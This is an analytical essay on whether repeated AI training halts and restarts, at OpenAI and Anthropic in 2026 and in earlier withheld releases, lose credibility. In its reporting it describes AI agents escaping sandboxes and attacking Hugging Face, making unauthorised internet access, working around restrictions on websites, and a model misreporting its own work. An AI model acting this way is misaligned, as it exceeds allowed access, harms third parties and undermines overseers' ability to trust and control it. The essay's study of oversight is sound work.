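# Repeated pause and resume cycles and the credibility of future safety halts

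## What a safety halt is and what it means to believe one

A safety halt is a stop to training, testing, release or operation that an organisation says it makes for safety reasons. Drug companies halt clinical trials, laboratories halt experiments on dangerous viruses, operators of driverless cars take them off the road, and in 2026 two of the largest AI companies halted some of their model training. A halt usually ends in a restart, when the organisation resumes some or all of the halted activity. A halt followed by a restart is a cycle.

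Suppose a company stops training an AI model after an accident, restarts within two weeks, and stops again some weeks later. How much should anyone believe the second halt? Observers of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced roughly this question between July and September 2026. Two opposite answers seem reasonable at first. Some people will expect the company to restart soon, whatever it now announces, because it did so last time. Others will conclude that the company is clearly willing to stop, because it has now done so twice at its own expense.

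### The parts of a halt

Every halt has a trigger, a scope, a condition for ending, someone who decides whether that condition has been met, and a moment when outsiders learn of the halt. Halts that look alike in a headline can differ in all of these.

The trigger for a safety halt may be a measured ability of the model or something the model has done. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eight set conditions for halting development. Most of those conditions concern ability. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a pause in training if a new model matched the abilities of one that needed a stricter security standard and that standard was not yet in place. Magic, which builds coding models, undertook to halt if its models passed certain benchmark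 scores before it had tests for dangerous abilities ready. OpenAI's first training halt of 2026 instead followed an incident in which its models attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The kind of trigger matters for belief because outsiders can ask the victim about an incident, while an ability trigger usually rests on the company's tests of its own models.

The scope of a halt is what stops and what continues. The title of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests a general stop, though the article explains the limits. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold after that, and smaller-scale training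 continued. An observer who read only headlines would have thought the halt was broader than it was and that it ended sooner than it did.

The restart condition is what must be true before work resumes, as stated by the organisation or ordered by a regulator. Companies vary widely in how carefully they write these conditions. Anthropic's pause was to last until the company had implemented its stricter security standard "and established it is sufficient for the model". That standard is set out in a separate document, so an outsider could in principle compare it with the facts. Microsoft's policy sets the end at "the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", without specifying any practice or measure. NVIDIA's policy mentions mechanisms for pausing development "when necessary" but, in the passage METR quotes, gives no condition for resuming.

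OpenAI's own framework calls for a halt to development of models with "Critical" abilities, which open a new route to severe harm, until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, calls this condition circular because the company decides what the standard requires and then whether it has met it. Nobody outside the company has seen the standard. The post adds that the numbers companies commit to in advance are all thresholds for acting, and that its writer found none for resuming. xAI's framework, which METR also quotes, is a partial exception, since it accepts a model for release only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. But that threshold applies to release, and xAI is not among the eight companies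 with a rule for halting development, so the complaint still holds for halts. OpenAI has since moved some way towards addressing it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

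Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decisions on risk, including whether to accept any that remains, after hearing from an internal advisory group. People much lower in the company can have the power to begin a halt. Under the rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026, an alert about a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, and if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is mistaken, the company expects them to pause the activity. A rule of this kind will produce many short halts, some of them false alarms. It would be odd to hold those against the company in the same way as an abandoned promise.

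The last part is when the company discloses the halt. The public often learns of a halt and its end at the same time. OpenAI disclosed its first training pause on 18 August, after its two weeks were over. The Alignment Forum post describes an earlier case, in which OpenAI stopped internal use of a model that had got around its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and disclosed the episode weeks after restoring access. OpenAI announced its second training halt while it was in force, but restarted training on 1 October and did not disclose this until 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If a company announces a halt at its start and states a restart condition, others can check whether it restarts on those terms, but if it announces the halt afterwards, they have only its own account of what happened.

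### Two claims inside one belief

The credibility of a halt is the probability observers give to two claims, that the halt responds to a real concern and that it will last until the concern is resolved. These claims should be kept separate, though people tend to conflate them, because a quick restart mostly affects belief in the second. An employee may be almost certain that a model did something dangerous and still expect management to have it running again by the end of the month.

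Press coverage of OpenAI's second halt shows that belief in the danger can grow while trust in the company's judgment falls. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, took the danger as given and asked whether the improved controls would be enough this time, since the measures that followed the first halt had apparently been insufficient. If anything, the new incident made the concern more believable, but it damaged trust in OpenAI's judgment that the earlier problem had been dealt with. A single figure for "the credibility of OpenAI's halts" would have hidden this difference.

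The second claim is about whether the problem was resolved, and the length of a halt is only a rough guide to that. A ten-day halt deserves full belief if the repair took nine days, but even a six-month halt fails if work resumes with the fault still there. Outsiders can see how long a halt lasted much better than they can see the repair, so they are likely to judge by length, which may hurt the reputation of a company with a fast and competent security team.

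The first claim can also be false while the second is true. A company short of money or computing power might need to pause anyway and call the pause a safety measure. It would then stay paused for as long as it had announced, even though there was never a hazard.

### Who is watching, and what they can see

The public and investors both see announcements and press reports, usually late, but investors care more about the cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, citing The Verge, noted that OpenAI slowed down while facing a possible stock-market listing and growing competition from Anthropic, Chinese laboratories and developers of freely downloadable models.

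Employees see far more, including which training runs stopped, whether the repair works, and how managers talked about the delay in private. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers inside the laboratories were worried because the problem was older and wider than they had first thought. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that without a pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave. Both men are outsiders, so their comments are thin evidence of what staff believe, but they do show that staff pay attention to a halt.

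Regulators see what the law or a voluntary arrangement entitles them to see. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to proceed with development only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, by criteria they define. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic face a voluntary US federal review whose details nobody has published.

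Even specialist evaluators, who stand somewhere between regulators and the public, may have to take a repair on trust. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review separate from the halts. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. The two groups said they had not verified the fixes, BNN Bloomberg reported.

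Rivals read a halt as news about both a shared hazard and a race, and the headline phrase "blinks first" refers to the race. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some training by 2 September. A rival deciding whether to slow down cares a great deal about how long the other company's halt will last. If it expects that company to resume work in a fortnight, it has less reason to see the halt as a chance to overtake or as the start of a common slowdown.

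### Type, signals, Bayes' rule and commitment

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will do, a player's type is a hidden trait. For example, someone buying a new house cannot see the foundations, so they cannot tell whether the builder is the type who skimps when nobody is looking. Here the players are developers, and a developer's type is how much it cares about safety when safety requires sacrifice, since any developer will favour safety that requires none.

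Both builders will tell the buyer that the foundations are sound. This is cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make, whether true or false, and the buyer learns little from it. The buyer learns more from a ten-year guarantee, because a builder who skimped would expect to pay for cracked walls and a careful builder would not. The guarantee is a costly signal, an action that reveals a player's type because it costs some types more than others. If an action cost both builders the same and brought both the same benefit, the buyer could not use it to tell them apart, however expensive it was.

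OpenAI's statement that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" was cheap talk, because readers had no accounts to check it against. The halt itself may have been a costly signal, depending on whether a developer with little interest in safety would have found the same halt harder to bear or would have halted anyway to calm the press.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. In its odds form it reads:

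odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under another. In an invented example, an observer puts the odds that a developer is careful rather than careless at 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. After a certain kind of accident, 80 per cent of careful developers would halt, as would 40 per cent of careless ones, for fear of bad publicity. If the developer halts, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 2 to 3 and the probability to 40 per cent.

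Two weeks later the developer restarts. Suppose that, among developers that halted, 30 per cent of the careful and 60 per cent of the careless would restart so soon. The ratio is now one half, so the observer's probability that the developer is careful falls from 40 per cent back to 25 per cent, where it was before the halt. Suppose instead that the pause is just as long, but the observer knows that the fault was small and that any developer could repair it in ten days. Careful and careless developers would then be equally likely to restart within two weeks, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 40 per cent.

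A commitment limits what a player can do later. Before work starts, the builder might sign a contract that gives the buyer's surveyor the right to stop the concrete pour. This is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it difficult or impossible to abandon an announced course later. The contract might add that the right lapses if the surveyor fails to turn up within five days. This is an escape clause, a condition stated in advance under which a commitment may be set aside. A published safety framework that a company is legally obliged to follow is somewhat like a commitment device, and binds the company more tightly than a press statement. But all twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for their own revision, and a company that may rewrite its halting rule has made a weaker commitment than the builder did.

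### Three possible answers

One view is that quick restarts make people less likely to believe later halts. On this view, observers see an early restart as much more typical of careless developers than careful ones, so the developer loses any credibility it gained by halting. After several cycles, observers expect every new halt to be brief. If so, they should respond less to each halt than to the one before, even when the danger is real.

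The opposite answer is that short halts build belief, because stopping is the difficult part. Work has to resume at some point after any successful repair, so a restart is little evidence against a developer, while each halt adds to its record of stopping when that was expensive. People would have more reason to distrust a developer that promises to halt but has never done it. If so, after a company has made several short halts, people will more easily believe that the concern behind its next one is real.

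The number and length of halts may also matter less than how developers decide and explain restarts. An observer who knows the condition for restarting, the evidence that it was met and who made that judgment has little need to judge a developer by how often or how long it halts. Two developers could then halt on the same dates for the same lengths of time and end up with opposite reputations.

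## The training halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI halted training twice, and Anthropic halted or postponed work three times. If quick restarts make people less likely to believe later halts, reactions to the later halts in this series should be more skeptical. The series is a poor test of this because the halts differed in cause and scope, and no poll measured belief before and after each one. But commentators gave reasons for their trust or distrust, so one can check whether earlier restarts were among them.

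### OpenAI's first halt

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its own agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) was attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI moved to shut the swarm down. According to Kahn, thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, and hundreds of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work and restarted them at different times. Straight after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one, letting some resume and requiring changes to others. In late July it also began the two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. During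 the halt, staff hardened the research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses (red-teaming) and extended the monitoring. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, and added a further monitoring requirement for it.

OpenAI did not restart everything on a single date. Some code execution resumed shortly after the attack, and reinforcement learning on the release models resumed in the first half of August. When OpenAI published its account on 18 August, the two weeks were over, but the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained stopped until staff could move them to more secure environments. Fortune noted that other research and work on customer products had continued throughout.

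*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article that the office of US congressman Ted Lieu posted on 10 August, reported that OpenAI had halted some "internal activities" involving a new model. Until 18 August, outsiders did not know what had stopped, for how long, or that part of it was already running again.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew the terms of the two-week halt until it had ended, so outsiders could not have known the condition for restarting. For the largest run, OpenAI said it would first use smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess how the model behaved, validate the safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. By 5 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of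 users, as the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *GPT-6 Astra上线，AGI时代真到来了吗？*. The launch may have made it harder for the public to remember that part of the August halt was still in force.

### OpenAI's second halt

On 17 September, OpenAI disclosed more worrying behaviour by its models and said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Three days later, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot during a test of searching for information.

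This was a small event compared with the July attack, but it mattered because it was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new controls in August. "The incident exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions," the company wrote in a technical report published on 25 September. It announced the second halt the same day, a few hours after disclosing that it was also reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites.

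The second halt was wider than the first, in August, when smaller-scale training and evaluation had continued. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Micah Carroll, who leads part of the company's preparedness work, wrote that "all inference" for those models (any running of them) would remain stopped until the company had hardened its systems further.

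This time OpenAI stated in advance when it would restart training. Its technical report committed it to staying paused until it had validated that the gap was closed and had done additional red-teaming. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a company statement that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. An inspector could check whether OpenAI had completed the two tasks in the technical report, but the condition in the press statement depends on the company's own confidence. The technical report's condition is better, but it covers only one gap. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about it.

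OpenAI also told the public that it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems emerge. This warning makes it harder to call a third halt a broken promise, but it may also encourage people to treat the next halt as routine.

Training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement, or eleven days after the incident if work stopped at once. The second halt was therefore shorter than the first, even though it was broader and followed a failed repair. Its cause, a configuration error, was much easier to fix than the defects behind the July attack, and the company had two months of practice by then, though an observer who judges halts by their length will find this one suspicious.

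When OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, it said it had barred internet access for training its most advanced models and had set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before resuming. These measures match the two tasks in the September technical report reasonably well.

Nobody outside OpenAI is reported to have checked whether the gap of 20 September had been closed by 1 October. Outside groups did other work on the company's security that year. METR was to review the July incidents. Redwood Research had studied how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack and concluded that they were pursuing high scores, with no longer-term scheme. The two groups also carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, which included fixes they had not verified. The review came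 out one day before OpenAI disclosed its restart, but the groups had done the work earlier in the year, and BNN Bloomberg presented it as a separate matter.

The closest thing to outside evidence is a flaw that OpenAI found by accident during the red-teaming. While testing its own defences, it discovered and reported a vulnerability in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, so outsiders can confirm that the exercise was serious enough to find a real weakness in other people's software. This is some evidence that OpenAI did the additional red-teaming it had promised, but it doesn't show that the original gap is closed.

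It is not known whether the run that OpenAI left on hold in August was resumed, abandoned or replaced, or is still on hold. The restart on 1 October covered reinforcement learning on OpenAI's frontier models, which may or may not include its largest planned run. The two Reuters reports carried by BNN Bloomberg and KSL do not mention that run. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing, for this run, the kind of safety documentation it had called for three days before the restart. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's first cycle has ended, and so cannot tell whether the company kept the more demanding of its two August commitments.

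### Anthropic's three halts

Anthropic disclosed its first halt in the week of 1 September. It said it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The halt covered some of the company's advanced training, but Nolan did not report its exact dates or any condition for restarting. She reported that Anthropic had made repairs by building a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person, and by cutting off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic also pointed to about 150 product engineers it had moved to security work, but that move started in April, so it could not have been a response to the July incidents. METR was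 to review these incidents too.

The missing dates affect how the summer's events are interpreted. On 14 August Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, and Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to stop. But Anthropic's halt lasted several weeks and ended by about 1 September, so the company had probably already stopped some training when the press was describing OpenAI as the first to back down. Anthropic's statement and its halt are compatible, since the new safeguards may have been what allowed training to resume. Still, for two weeks observers compared the companies based on what each had chosen to disclose.

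Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but imposed a narrower halt, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The third halt was a different kind of pause, a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had put off this stage for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduced the passage. Amodei said that the delay was "at least six weeks, from November to January",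 that it was mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and that no incident had prompted it. Research and development continued during the delay. He also said the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, away from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic announced this delay while it was in force and gave the earliest date it could end. It had done neither in the summer. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The restart therefore depends on Anthropic judging that it has met a higher standard of alignment and security, which Amodei's passage does not specify. This is the hardest of the five halts to observe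 from outside, because the company postponed a run it had not begun and so there was no interruption to notice.

| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Length | Restart condition | Outside check of the condition | Delay before disclosing the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; largest planned run held for longer | Two weeks; unknown for the largest run | None known in advance; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | None reported | Two weeks at most; no restart of the largest run disclosed |
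| OpenAI, September to October | Agent's unauthorised internet access | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 6 to 11 days | Gap closed and additional red-teaming done | None reported | 22 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | None reported | None reported | Unknown, as the restart date is unpublished |
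| Anthropic, October | Claude's unintended actions on real websites | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No restart known |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Higher standard of alignment and security, judged by Anthropic | None reported | Still halted in early December |

### Reactions, in order

On 10 August, when outsiders knew only the outline of OpenAI's first halt, Axios warned that a temporary pause might not be enough. After the 18 August disclosure, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the halt as keeping an old promise, writing that the company had "always said we would take action" if AI abilities outstripped safety work.

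Two weeks later, after Anthropic's halt had also become public, Nolan spoke to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards. Adler called the changes of pace "a good first step" but said that so far there had been only "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He wanted all the leading developers to pace their work in a way that outsiders could predict and verify. He added that the companies should use the time they gained to put in serious preventative controls, which he said still seemed to be missing.

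Adler's complaint would also apply to a developer that had halted once and never restarted, and he did not accuse either company of insincerity. If halts are ad hoc and nobody can verify them, outsiders cannot predict what will start or end the next one, or find out afterwards whether the company did what it said. Past halts then help outsiders very little, because each one shows only what the company decided to do on that occasion.

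Other reactions were warmer. Roon, a commentator on X who many people believe is an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the two halts were a success for an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had sought a way to slow development. He wanted the companies to act "proactively" next time, before any loss of control. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's November delay was proactive in this sense.

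Kahn's reaction to the second OpenAI halt was the only one that plainly rested on an earlier cycle. Kahn doubted that new controls would hold when the August controls had not. Within days, OpenAI had also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*), so it was not acting as if it only wanted to return to normal. President Donald Trump, who regards fears about AI as overblown, said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He was talking about national policy and doubted the hazard itself, so more patience from OpenAI would probably not have changed his mind.

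Anthropic's November announcement drew the widest range of responses, including a rise of roughly 7 per cent in the company's share price when trading opened after Amodei's post. Anthropic had listed on the Nasdaq earlier that month.

The rise in Anthropic's share price has several possible explanations. Investors may have doubted that the company was really giving up six weeks in a race. But investors who believed it might also have bought, if they expected better security to prevent a theft of the weights or an expensive accident, or if they thought customers and regulators would reward caution. Investors may also have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. The opening price on one day, in a stock less than a month old, is too little evidence to tell which explanation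 is right. It shows at most that investors as a group did not see the delay as a serious loss with nothing to offset it. It also cannot show whether investors' beliefs had changed since the summer, because Anthropic had no listed shares at the time of its first halt.

The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a response. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called Amodei's post a step in the right direction. In the group's model, delaying the pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. He noted that Anthropic was not stopping its research and development, and he expected more from the company's trial of a 14-day waiting period before using new models for research, provided that the company continued it.

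Lifland estimated that the six-week delay would postpone the date at which AI becomes dangerous by 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. Amodei had described the same six weeks as "very substantial", given that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are compatible because Amodei was measuring the delay against Anthropic's lead over its rivals. A company can lose ground to competitors without much changing the date at which AI becomes dangerous. Lifland's estimate also assumes the delay is real, so someone can accept it and still be certain that Anthropic's concern is sincere and that it will keep its word until January.

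Readers on LessWrong argued about whether the halt was sincere. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether there was any way to tell if the announcement was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models, in which case it would have spent the next weeks and the freed computing power on later stages of training anyway. The doubt is a good one, because a gap in the schedule would look the same from outside as a sacrifice for safety. Anthropic's records of how it used its computers would show which it was, but outsiders do not have them.

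Commenters gave reasons to believe the pause was real that did not depend on seeing the company's records. Jacob Young thought an employee would probably blow the whistle if the company were using such a public statement as cover. Afterimage reasoned that a mostly fake pause would lose Anthropic its remaining trust for very little gain, and expected Amodei to try one only in the last few months before superintelligence. RogerDearnaley pointed to the staff transfers as a further sacrifice. He also mentioned in passing that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount that autumn, so he, at least, took OpenAI's slowdown as a real loss of time.

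### Whether the later halts were believed less

None of the critics described here argued in November that Anthropic would probably resume training in December rather than January because it had restarted soon after its summer halt. One would expect sceptics to make that argument if earlier restarts were eroding belief. Archimedes was worried about the training schedule. Another commenter on the same post was suspicious because the six weeks would end at about the time the new US Congress took its seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to how Anthropic has behaved over years. He gives it a mixed record, in which it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not do the right thing, and is sometimes forced into decisions by pressures that are hard to see. He also considers its safety practices "woefully inadequate" even at their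 best, and thinks that its strategy of racing to set a good example pushes others to race as well.

Much of the distrust of Anthropic predated the delay. Some prominent safety researchers had already broken with the company. Days before its stock-market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. People who want that ban would be unimpressed by a six-week delay even if it were Anthropic's first halt, so their distrust is not evidence that halts lose credibility when they are repeated.

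Kahn's doubt about OpenAI did come from an earlier cycle, but it arose from the failure of the company's new controls rather than from the restart itself. OpenAI resumed work in August with those controls in place, and an agent then got past them. Had they held, the restart would have counted in the company's favour or been forgotten. By Bayes' rule, the failure is evidence of a premature restart, because it is more probable if a company restarts too early than if it waits until the work is done. This evidence is not conclusive, since a careful company can also miss a configuration error, but it is far more informative than the length of the halt.

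The 2026 record contains one clear case of an observer discounting a halt because of an earlier pause and resume cycle. Much of the other distrust had different causes, and several people credited the latest halt as readily as anyone had credited the first. This is weak evidence against the view that quick restarts soon make people stop believing in halts, because observers knew little about the restarts when they reacted. OpenAI's second restart became public only on 23 October, and Anthropic never published the date of its first, so people who judged the September halt knew of at most one OpenAI restart. No one has yet had to judge an OpenAI training halt knowing that the previous two ended within a fortnight.

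## AI models and features withheld, then released

When a developer withholds a product and later releases it, outsiders can see both events. OpenAI did not disclose for three weeks that it had restarted training on 1 October, but its customers would have noticed a model launch. If a company withheld a model because people might misuse it, releasing the model also lets anyone test that warning to some extent by looking for misuse. The warning behind a training halt is harder to test because the hazard usually stays inside the company's own computers.

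Withheld releases are an imperfect comparison for safety pauses, because companies often release something different from what they held back. A developer may shelve one model and release its successor under a new name, and a harmless launch of the successor is little evidence about the shelved model. A company can also keep training a withheld model and using it internally, so the decision to withhold it shows more about how the company sees the danger to customers than about how it sees the danger in its own laboratories.

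### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 14 February 2019. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* included samples of the model's output. OpenAI published only a version about a twelfth of the size, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

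In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. The phrase "too dangerous to release", still associated with GPT-2, came from headlines.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. A version with about 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. The company had set a date for reviewing its policy but had not set a level of misuse at which it would stop the releases.

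OpenAI published its findings with the final release. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, so the last step made the text only slightly more credible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's output about 95 per cent of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

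James Vincent's report for The Verge that week was headlined *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share*. Within nine months, an experiment that its own designers were unsure about was being retold as a confident prediction that had failed. That version is a convenient reply to any developer that warns about a newer model, because it suggests that OpenAI said the same in 2019, released the model anyway, and nothing much happened.

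The reply is some evidence about OpenAI's judgment and about the temptation to advertise a product by calling it dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence about the hazard of a newer model. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) trial that tested whether models can mount new kinds of attack on a well-defended corporate network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one. If abilities can change that much between models from the same company, the fact that a 2019 model was harmless is a poor guide to whether a newer one is. The misuses that OpenAI listed did become common later, with much better models, so the company was wrong more about the timing than about the kind of harm.

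### Gemini's images of people

Google misjudged how long its February 2024 suspension of a Gemini feature would last. The chatbot had begun to produce historically absurd pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War. On 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. This was a safety halt only in a loose sense, because the images were inaccurate and offensive but put nobody in physical danger.

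Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained the fault the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan promised significant improvement and extensive testing before the feature returned, but gave no date. A few days later, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have it back within a couple of weeks.

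Google's pause on generating images of people lasted about six months. On 28 August it announced that the feature would return with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users working in English. Google still barred photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of children, and it warned that not every image would be right.

The halt lasted about thirteen times as long as Hassabis had forecast, but this probably harmed its credibility less than resuming earlier than forecast would have. If Google had only wanted the headlines to stop, it could have restored the feature in March. The long delay suggests that Google was working to a standard, or at least that it cared more about avoiding a second embarrassment than about restoring the feature quickly. Users could also check the repair themselves by requesting the same pictures again, whereas nobody outside OpenAI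 can check whether a configuration error in a training cluster has been fixed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra and expanding its safety tests. The model launched in early September. On 28 September, three days after announcing its second training halt, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October.

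Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe, which OpenAI calls a "scope authorization" problem. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult jobs without help, and Jain connected this to its unauthorised behaviour. The statement quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* said that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

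Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or abandoned it. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Judging the restart of a delayed release means checking whether the model met the condition for its return, but if OpenAI scrapped the model, the only remaining test is whether its replacement passes the tests the original failed.

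OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later, on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra*). Customers waiting for a new Astra therefore got one roughly two to seven weeks later than planned. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept using the 6.1 name. It launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, the day after the cancellation, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 26 October, covers a related model called GPT-6.1 Terra. A customer who remembered only that "6.1" had failed its safety tests could easily have concluded that OpenAI reversed its decision within a day.

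It is hard to establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven main findings in OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a launch. In those findings, OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1 Astra, and does not say that it meets the standard. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work, but the new model was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.

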